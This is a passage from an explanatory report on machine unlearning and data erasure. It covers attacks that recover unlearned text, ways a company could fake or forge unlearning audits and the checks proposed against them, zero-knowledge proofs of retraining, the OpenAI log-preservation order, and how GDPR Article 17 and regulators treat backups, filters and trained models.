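Wu and colleagues recovered deleted text by comparing the old and new models' probabilities for each next word. Du and colleagues tested an attacker with less access, who can only submit a text and see a score for the expected label. If the score changes a lot between the two models, the attacker guesses that the company unlearned the text.

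The score was calculated in three ways from p, the probability the model assigned to the label. The table shows the average number of texts, out of 64 audited, that the attacker identified correctly while making one mistake.

| Unlearning method | p | −log p | log(p / (1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4.6 | 27.6 | 4.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 14.3 | 4.7 | 18.2 |
| NPO | 10.6 | 5.9 | 21.8 |
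| Task vector | 14.0 | 4.7 | 18.1 |

The researchers conclude that retraining is the most vulnerable method, but that is true for only one of the three scores. On the other two, it is the least vulnerable method in the table. An attacker would have to know in advance which score to use.

An attacker with both sets of weights can go further and reconstruct some of the unlearned text. When the researchers unlearned one text from a model trained on 1,000 texts, they could reconstruct up to about 80% of its words on one model and around 40% on the other, provided they knew which unlearning method the developer had used.

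An audit that compares the two models therefore has a cost. The change that convinces the auditor could also reveal to someone else that Keller was a patient. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, try to keep this evidence available to the company and hidden from everyone else. For each text, the company calculates

G = average over the words of (log p_original − log p_unlearned)

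It then checks whether G is higher for the deleted texts than for the retained ones. The researchers tested 11 unlearning methods on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. None met all four of their criteria, which were providing this evidence, hiding the deletion from outsiders, forgetting the deleted data and retaining the rest.

The remedy has two stages. If a method leaves too small a gap, the first stage is to train the edited model further until G for the deleted texts reaches about 6, which makes each word roughly 400 times less likely on average. In the second stage, the original model drafts an answer to each question. If the draft's gap is too large, the program discards it and tries again with the rejected words blocked.

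The evidence is much weaker than it looks because the company trains the gap into the model directly. A large gap shows that the training worked, but the information may still be in the model. The clinic would also still be running the original model behind a filter, which is the kind of unlearning most like a tombstone.

### Faking the outputs

The company being audited controls what its model returns, so it could fake the results of an unlearning test. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, warn that a model can pass one unlearning test and fail another, so a company could also present only the results it likes.

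Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built two such fakes for image classifiers:

- To fake the removal of a whole class, such as every photo of one person, they retrained only the model's last layer, which turns its internal features into a prediction. It then gave uncertain answers for that class.
- To fake the removal of individual pictures, they left the model alone and put a lookup table in front of it. When someone submitted a listed picture, the table returned the model's prediction for a different picture of the same class, one it had never trained on.

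In both cases, the computation that produced the model's internal features stayed intact. Three kinds of output test, based on accuracy, membership inference and the difference between the old and new predictions, accepted an average of 97.0% of the fake class removals and 97.7% of the fake picture removals.

The lookup table matches only exact copies of the listed pictures, so an auditor could probably expose it by cropping a picture slightly. The retrained last layer would be harder to detect this way because it responds to every picture in the class.

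### Checking the computation inside

Zhou and colleagues propose an internal check called RUV, short for Representation Unlearning Verification. The auditor runs the original and edited models on the same pictures and records their activations. For each picture, RUV measures four changes:

- which of the model's units are most active
- the direction of the whole list of activations
- which reference pictures have the most similar activations
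- how closely the picture still resembles others with the same label, compared with what is normal for that model

Any further training changes a model's activations, so RUV also measures these changes for pictures the company was supposed to keep. It subtracts their average change from that of the deleted pictures. Then it shuffles the labels "deleted" and "kept" many times to see how large a difference chance could produce. It accepts the company's claim only if at least two of its four measures show a difference above a threshold.

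Suppose the differences are 4.1, 3.2, 1.0 and 0.4 standard deviations above what chance would give, and the threshold is 2.1. RUV accepts the claim because the second figure, 3.2, is above the threshold. If the second figure were 1.2, RUV would reject the claim, however large the first was.

| Request | Genuine unlearning rejected | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a class | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Remove individual pictures | 5.1% | 0.2% |

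These error rates are low, but a removal counted as "genuine" if the researchers had run any recognized unlearning method, and four of those methods were approximate. RUV can confirm that something specific to the deleted pictures changed inside the model, but not that the pictures are unrecoverable. It also accepts many incomplete removals. When the researchers retrained a model with a quarter of the data due for deletion still included, RUV accepted 84% of the class removals and 65% of the picture removals.

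The main tests on individual pictures removed 10% of the training data at once. A single record would be much harder to audit, because one deleted note and one control can be labeled in only two ways. RUV has not yet been extended to models that generate text.

The auditor also needs the deleted data and the original model. The clinic would have to keep Keller's note and the model that learned from it until the audit was over, which delays the deletion it is trying to prove. The check also covers only the model the clinic submits. Zhou and colleagues argue that faking the internal changes would take at least as much work as unlearning, but it would be easier for a dishonest clinic to submit a properly unlearned model and keep using the old one.

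### Why the weights don't show which data the clinic used

Perhaps the clinic could hand over its weights, its checkpoints and a training log like the one needed for replay. An auditor could then repeat any step and check that it produces the next checkpoint.

Thudi et al.'s *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* shows how a company could forge such a log. Training uses only the average of the gradients in a batch, and different batches can produce the same average. Suppose a model has two weights, currently 0.50 and 0.20, and the step size is 0.1.

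| Batch | Gradients | Average | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller and patient A | (3, −1) and (−1, 3) | (1, 1) | 0.40 and 0.10 |
| Patients B and C | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 0.40 and 0.10 |

If a batch without Keller's record produces the same model update as the batch the clinic trained on, the clinic can enter that batch in the log instead. An auditor who repeats the logged step will get the expected update and find no mention of Keller, even though the model hasn't changed.

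Two different batches are unlikely to have exactly the same average gradient in a model with billions of weights. A close match is easier to find with large batches, because averages over many records vary less. If records are drawn independently from the same source, making a batch four times as large typically halves the distance between its average gradient and the overall average. Auditors usually have to allow small differences anyway, since the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

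The researchers tried this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. For each training step that used a chosen picture, they drew random batches without it and kept the one whose result was closest to the original. With 1,000 pictures in a batch, the new weights differed from the original ones by about 0.000001. The difference was this small partly because the step size was 0.01, and the average gradients differed by about 100 times as much.

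Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can't prove unlearning with the weights or the log, and that an auditor can check only whether the company ran a particular algorithm. Their experiment used one small network, but the argument applies to any training method that averages gradients over a batch.

The argument is weaker when an auditor can repeat the training exactly. Abdullah X's replays matched their reference runs bit for bit, and an auditor with that setup could reject any forged batch that gave only a close match. The clinic would then have to actually train on the forged batches. The resulting model would never have processed Keller's note directly, but the clinic would have chosen its training data to imitate the note's effect.

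### Proving that a computation ran

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses such proofs to show that a company retrained a model without certain records, while keeping the model and data private.

The method relies on commitments. A commitment is a short published value that fixes a set of data without revealing it, like a sealed envelope whose contents nobody can swap. The clinic would proceed as follows:

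1. It publishes a commitment to its training data.
2. When Keller asks for deletion, it makes a list with one bit for each record, 0 for hers and 1 for the others, and publishes a commitment to the list. Each person who supplied data checks and signs the commitment for their own part.
3. It retrains the model, multiplying each record's contribution by its bit.
4. It publishes a commitment to the new model, with a proof that the model came from this calculation on this data and these bits.

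For a batch of three records, the average gradient becomes

(b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + b₃g₃) / (b₁ + b₂ + b₃)

In the clinic's model of recovery times, the three patients' gradients were 3, 1 and Keller's −4. With her bit set to 0, the average is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, as if she weren't in the data. When another patient asks for deletion later, the system combines the new list with the old one so that a 0 can never change back to 1.

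This kind of proof doesn't prevent forging by itself, because the clinic could still choose batches that imitate Keller's note. Wang and colleagues therefore require the batches to be drawn with random numbers that anyone can verify and the clinic can't influence. With 256 records and batches of ten, the clinic could otherwise choose from about 270 million billion batches. Under their rule, it must use the 26 that the random numbers produce in each pass through the data.

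A second safeguard checks for records whose gradients nearly match the deleted record's. If Keller has a twin with a nearly identical history, the twin's record could preserve much of her influence in any batch. The system can detect such records, but the researchers leave open what to do about them, since removing one would affect someone who never asked for deletion.

They measured the cost of a single training step with 50 records on an ordinary desktop-class processor:

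| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Proof for a linear model with four inputs | 0.37 seconds |
| Proof for a neural network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs | 0.94 seconds |
| Proof that checks for near-identical gradients | 0.62 seconds |
| One-time setup | 8.9 seconds |
| Verification | 0.2 seconds |

The proof is 192 bytes. Its size and verification time don't grow with the number of steps, but the time to create it does. At 0.94 seconds a step, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 2.6 hours for a network with roughly 40 weights. These tests don't show whether the method would be practical for the clinic's language model.

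The setup also depends on a deletion that is hard to prove. It uses secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps them can create false proofs, so somebody has to destroy them. Sharing the setup among several parties reduces this risk, because it is secure as long as one of them is honest.

### Copies outside the proof

In zkUnlearner, the committed dataset never changes, so the clinic doesn't have to publish a new commitment after every request. But Keller's note stays in that dataset, and the clinic apparently needs the full dataset to create later proofs. Her bit keeps the note out of the training calculation while its text stays in storage, so the mask works as a logical deletion. An earlier system moved the hashes of deleted records to a separate public list. According to Wang and colleagues, this was less efficient and revealed how many records the company had deleted and where they had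 been in the data.

The proof also covers only the committed model. The auditor would still have to check that the model on the clinic's server, which patients and doctors use, matches the commitment. Even then, the old model could be running somewhere else.

A proof about a computation can't rule out a copy of the data that the computation didn't use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't stop a company from secretly passing people's data to others, because the company needs direct access to the data for training. They consider this unlikely because the data gives the company a competitive advantage, but that advantage is also a reason to keep a copy.

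## What the law accepts as erasure

A court can also order a company to keep deleted data. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. In Europe, regulators are still working out how the right to erasure applies to backups and trained models.

### How a lawsuit stopped a scheduled deletion

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying millions of Times articles to build their models. Other publishers joined the case and asked for ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence.

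In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all its logs, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the conversations that users wanted deleted. OpenAI replied that its users had asked for deletion and that privacy laws around the world provided for such requests. By May it still hadn't said whether it would keep the data, so Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

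When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI normally removes it from the user's account immediately and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). The court order in The New York Times' lawsuit stopped the permanent deletion for the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and for most customers of the developer interface. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, as well as developers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose data OpenAI never stores.

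OpenAI says the data it held dates from April to September 2025, although the order came on 13 May. The 30-day delay before erasure probably explains the earlier start. A chat deleted on 20 April was due to be erased by 20 May, so it may still have been stored when the order arrived.

OpenAI argued in its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), that the order forced it to abandon its commitment to let users control their data. Wang had already declined to reconsider the order because she thought it was too early to judge whether it was proportionate, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. The district judge rejected the objection and pointed to OpenAI's user agreement, *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reported. OpenAI promises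 to delete chats within 30 days except for data it must keep for legal reasons, but probably few people who press "delete" are thinking of that exception.

The two sides later agreed to end the duty from 26 September 2025, and the court approved the agreement on 9 October. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) treats conversations differently depending on where they came from:

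| Conversations | OpenAI's duty after 26 September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Most newly deleted ones | None under this order |
| Already set aside, from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK | None under this order |
| Already set aside, from elsewhere | Keep them |
| From accounts linked to almost 90 web domains chosen by the publishers | Keep old and new ones, wherever they came from |

The order allows OpenAI to erase the European conversations but doesn't set a date for doing so. OpenAI said in October 2025 that the remaining data was in a separate system, open only to a small legal and security team, and that it wasn't handing the data over "at this time". The agreement has no end date, and the case was still awaiting a ruling in November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI therefore probably still has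 chats that users deleted in the spring of 2025.

The publishers have kept pressing for logs. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reciting books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These weren't necessarily chats that users had deleted. In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for "hiding and destroying evidence", according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Deleting a log can protect a user's privacy but also destroy evidence that another party needs in court.

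The clinic's database has the same weakness as OpenAI's 30-day schedule. After the clinic deletes Keller's row, a court order can still reach her diagnosis until compaction removes it. Lethe's deadline would shorten that period, but a court could order the clinic to switch it off.

### What Article 17 requires

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a company must erase someone's personal data "without undue delay" if at least one of six grounds applies:

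- The company no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
- The person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal ground for using the data.
- The person successfully objects to its use.
- The company used the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires its erasure.
- The company collected it for an online service offered to a child.

There are also five exceptions, which cover freedom of expression, legal duties and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. Each applies only as far as the company needs the data for that purpose.

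If Keller's clinic is in Germany, the law generally requires it to keep her medical record for ten years after treatment, so it may have to refuse to erase her row. But that duty doesn't require it to keep a copy of her visit note in a search engine, and certainly not in a language model's training data, so it has to decide about each copy separately.

A company with a good reason to refuse an erasure request should still restrict who can use the data, according to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), the European regulators' joint review of erasure in 2025. So the clinic may be right to hide the medical record's row from ordinary queries. The review also found that some companies apply the exceptions automatically, without considering each request.

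OpenAI couldn't easily have used the exception for legal duties to justify keeping Europeans' chats, because that exception covers only duties under EU law or the law of a member state. The exception for legal claims has no such limit, so it would have been a better argument.

The GDPR leaves open how soon data must be gone and how deep the deletion must go. A company has one month to tell the person what it has done about the request, and up to two more months in some cases, but this deadline is for the reply. Sun and colleagues point out that the regulation doesn't specify whether a company must delete data from every layer of its systems, down to the hardware, or can just stop its service from using the data. They also cite tests in which deleting data immediately slowed two popular databases by up to 20%.

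The GDPR doesn't define "erasure". It lists "erasure or destruction" among the things a company can do with data, which suggests that the two can differ. Austria's data protection regulator used this argument in 2018 to accept anonymization as a form of erasure. But the EU's Court of Justice wrote in *Nowak* (2017) that erasing exam scripts meant destroying them. The court made this remark in passing and was applying an older law, so it only weakly supports requiring companies to overwrite every disk block.

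### Backups, masking and data "beyond use"

Half of the authorities that responded in the joint review had concerns about backups. Many companies had no procedure for applying erasure requests to backups and waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. One regulator found that some companies deleted data in stages over such long periods that it was hard to tell whether they had acted "without undue delay".

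The EDPB accepts that changing a backup can be unwise, since the company may need it intact after a ransomware attack. In that case the company should keep a list of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. The clinic already needs such a list to stop Keller's row from returning with an old Cassandra snapshot. But the review sets no maximum age for a backup. It suggests that the EDPB publish guidance on what "without undue delay" means here, so a company can't yet be sure that either a 30-day cycle or Google Cloud's 180 days is acceptable.

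The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has a more developed approach. It allows a company to put data "beyond use" when it can't delete the data immediately. In guidance that predates the GDPR, the ICO set four conditions:

1. The company can't use the data, or won't try to use it, for any decision about the person.
2. It gives no other organization access.
3. It protects the data with suitable security.
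4. It commits to deleting the data permanently when that becomes possible.

Its more recent guidance applies the idea to backups. A company can leave a deleted record in a backup until the normal schedule replaces it, as long as it doesn't use the record for anything else and tells the person clearly what will happen.

A Cassandra tombstone could satisfy these conditions if the clinic restricts access to the files and runs compaction on a schedule. A tombstone would be hard to defend in a table with time-window compaction, which might never merge the tombstone with Keller's row. OpenAI also keeps its held chats under tight security, but it keeps them because another party may need them, which is hard to reconcile with the second condition.

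Masking part of a record isn't enough to count as erasure. The joint review found companies that replaced a few details or swapped a name for a code and called the result anonymous, although someone could still identify the person. It was more favorable toward a company that, at the end of the retention period, moves all of a person's data out of employees' reach and permanently erases it one month later. This is logical deletion followed by erasure on a fixed date. The regulators don't seem to object to hiding data before erasing it. However, the review's recommendations aren't binding, and most of its evidence came from companies' answers to a questionnaire.

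### Whether a model contains personal data

Hamburg's data protection regulator argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model's weights contain no personal data, because the model breaks text into fragments and stores only statistical relationships between them. If this is right, Article 17 gives Keller no right to have anything removed from the weights, though she can demand the erasure of her note from the training file and object to what a chatbot writes about her. Under the same view, even if the clinic trained the model unlawfully, using it afterwards could still be lawful.

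The European Data Protection Board disagreed in Opinion 28/2024, issued that December at the Irish regulator's request. It concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators have to examine each case. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

- that someone could extract the person's data from the model directly
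- that the model would reveal the data in response to a query, whether or not the user was looking for it

The assessment has to consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use.

The Board's approach fits the technical evidence better than Hamburg's. Hamburg is right that no single weight contains Keller's diagnosis, but no single byte of a compressed file would contain it either, and nobody would call the file anonymous for that reason. Wu and colleagues' model could complete some of its training notes word for word. Hamburg's description may still be accurate for someone whose data appeared once in a very large collection and left no recoverable trace.

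Courts have disagreed on a similar question in copyright law, whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they had memorized. A week earlier, London's High Court had decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of the pictures used to train it, because it didn't store them. Neither court applied the GDPR, and the models were different, but the Munich judgment makes it harder to argue that weights can never contain a text.

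The answer may also depend on who holds the model. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided, in *EDPS v. SRB*, that coded data can be personal for the organization that can identify people from it but not for every recipient. By that reasoning, the weights might contain Keller's personal data when the clinic holds them, but not when the holder is a stranger with no realistic way to connect the output with her. The Board is preparing guidelines on anonymization that take the ruling into account.

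French guidance is closer to the Board's position than to Hamburg's. People can exercise their rights over both training data and models that aren't anonymous, according to CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights*.

Ireland matters more than most countries because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. In September 2026 its regulator, the Data Protection Commission, published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, a report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. The regulator announced that it had dealt with about 180 products and services and had obtained improvements in areas such as transparency and data minimization (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The report has chapters on the legal basis for training and the right to object, but none on erasing data from a finished model.

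The Data Protection Commission has concentrated on keeping data out of AI training. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* of 4 December 2026, it announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages, a practice it considers a breach of the GDPR. It also warned that companies may not train on sensitive data, such as health records, unless they fully comply with the law. A clinic that trained on patients' notes might first have to show that the training was lawful. If the training was unlawful, Keller would have another ground for erasure.

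### Filters and approximate unlearning

No European authority appears to have said that an output filter or approximate unlearning always counts as erasure, though some regulators leave room for them. The French regulator, CNIL, prefers retraining where the effort is proportionate, and it lets a company save up requests and handle them together in a periodic run. Where retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL will consider a filter that works well enough. The filter is then a substitute for erasure, and the data isn't treated as erased.

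Technology companies strongly recommended filters in a UK consultation, according to ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, while most comments on unlearning described it as theoretically possible but not currently practical. These were the respondents' opinions, not the regulator's. EDPB's *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights* (2025), an expert report on the Board's website, lists deleting the model and retraining it without the person's data as a possible method. It adds that good records of where data came from are necessary but not sufficient, because they don't show how the data affected the model.

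Approximate unlearning might still help under the Board's 2024 opinion. If an edit made it very unlikely that anyone could recover Keller's data, the model might no longer contain her personal data, and Article 17 would then not apply to it. The clinic would have to show that the edit holds up against the recovery methods people are likely to use. If it had published the weights, those methods would surely include quantization and probably a little fine-tuning. Quantization brought back much of the supposedly forgotten text in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A model that only the clinic's doctors can query faces fewer realistic attacks, so the same edit might be enough for that model but not for a public one.

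A filter is less convincing by this standard, because someone with the weights might still be able to extract her diagnosis.

In *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad also doubt that approximate methods and filters are precise enough for strict legal requirements. They recommend exact or certified unlearning for legally important requests and lighter filters for everyday safety. They even argue that a model can frustrate the aims of privacy law when it behaves just like one trained without the data. This seems too strict if the concern is Keller's own data, since any remaining pattern would have come from other people's records. Their worry is more justified when someone also has the old model and can compare the two.

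A change to the GDPR that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 could give filters a firmer legal basis. It was still a proposal in September 2026, when campaigners warned that it put AI companies' interests above citizens' rights, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). The Commission's original draft covers sensitive data that gets into a training set or model despite efforts to keep it out. The company would have to remove the data, but if that took disproportionate effort, it could instead prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching other people.

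This would be the clearest acceptance of suppression so far, although the draft treats suppression as an alternative to removal. It probably wouldn't help the clinic, which put Keller's diagnosis into its training data on purpose.

### Orders to delete a model

US regulators have avoided the problem of removing data from a model by requiring companies to delete the whole model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did this in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app. According to the FTC, Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them indefinitely. It had also used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The settlement required it to delete three things:

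- the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts
- the face embeddings of people who hadn't expressly agreed to their use
- any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos

The FTC imposed similar requirements on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over data collected from children, and on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over facial recognition in its shops. These cases show that a regulator can treat embeddings and models as products of the data and require companies to delete them too. But each case concerned a company's handling of many people's data, and none began with one person's request to remove one record from an otherwise lawful model.

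European regulators can also order a model deleted, though none appears to have done so for a large language model. The Board's 2024 opinion lists deletion among the possible responses to unlawful training, along with fines and the erasure of some or all of the training data, and asks regulators to keep the measure proportionate. Hutson and colleagues likewise want the remedy to match the harm, with targeted unlearning for smaller problems and deletion of the model for serious ones.

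If the clinic could retrain the model without Keller's note at a reasonable cost, a regulator would probably consider deleting the model excessive, because hers is only one of the few thousand notes it was trained on. If the clinic had no right to train on any of the notes, removing hers wouldn't solve the problem, and an order to delete the whole model would be much easier to justify.
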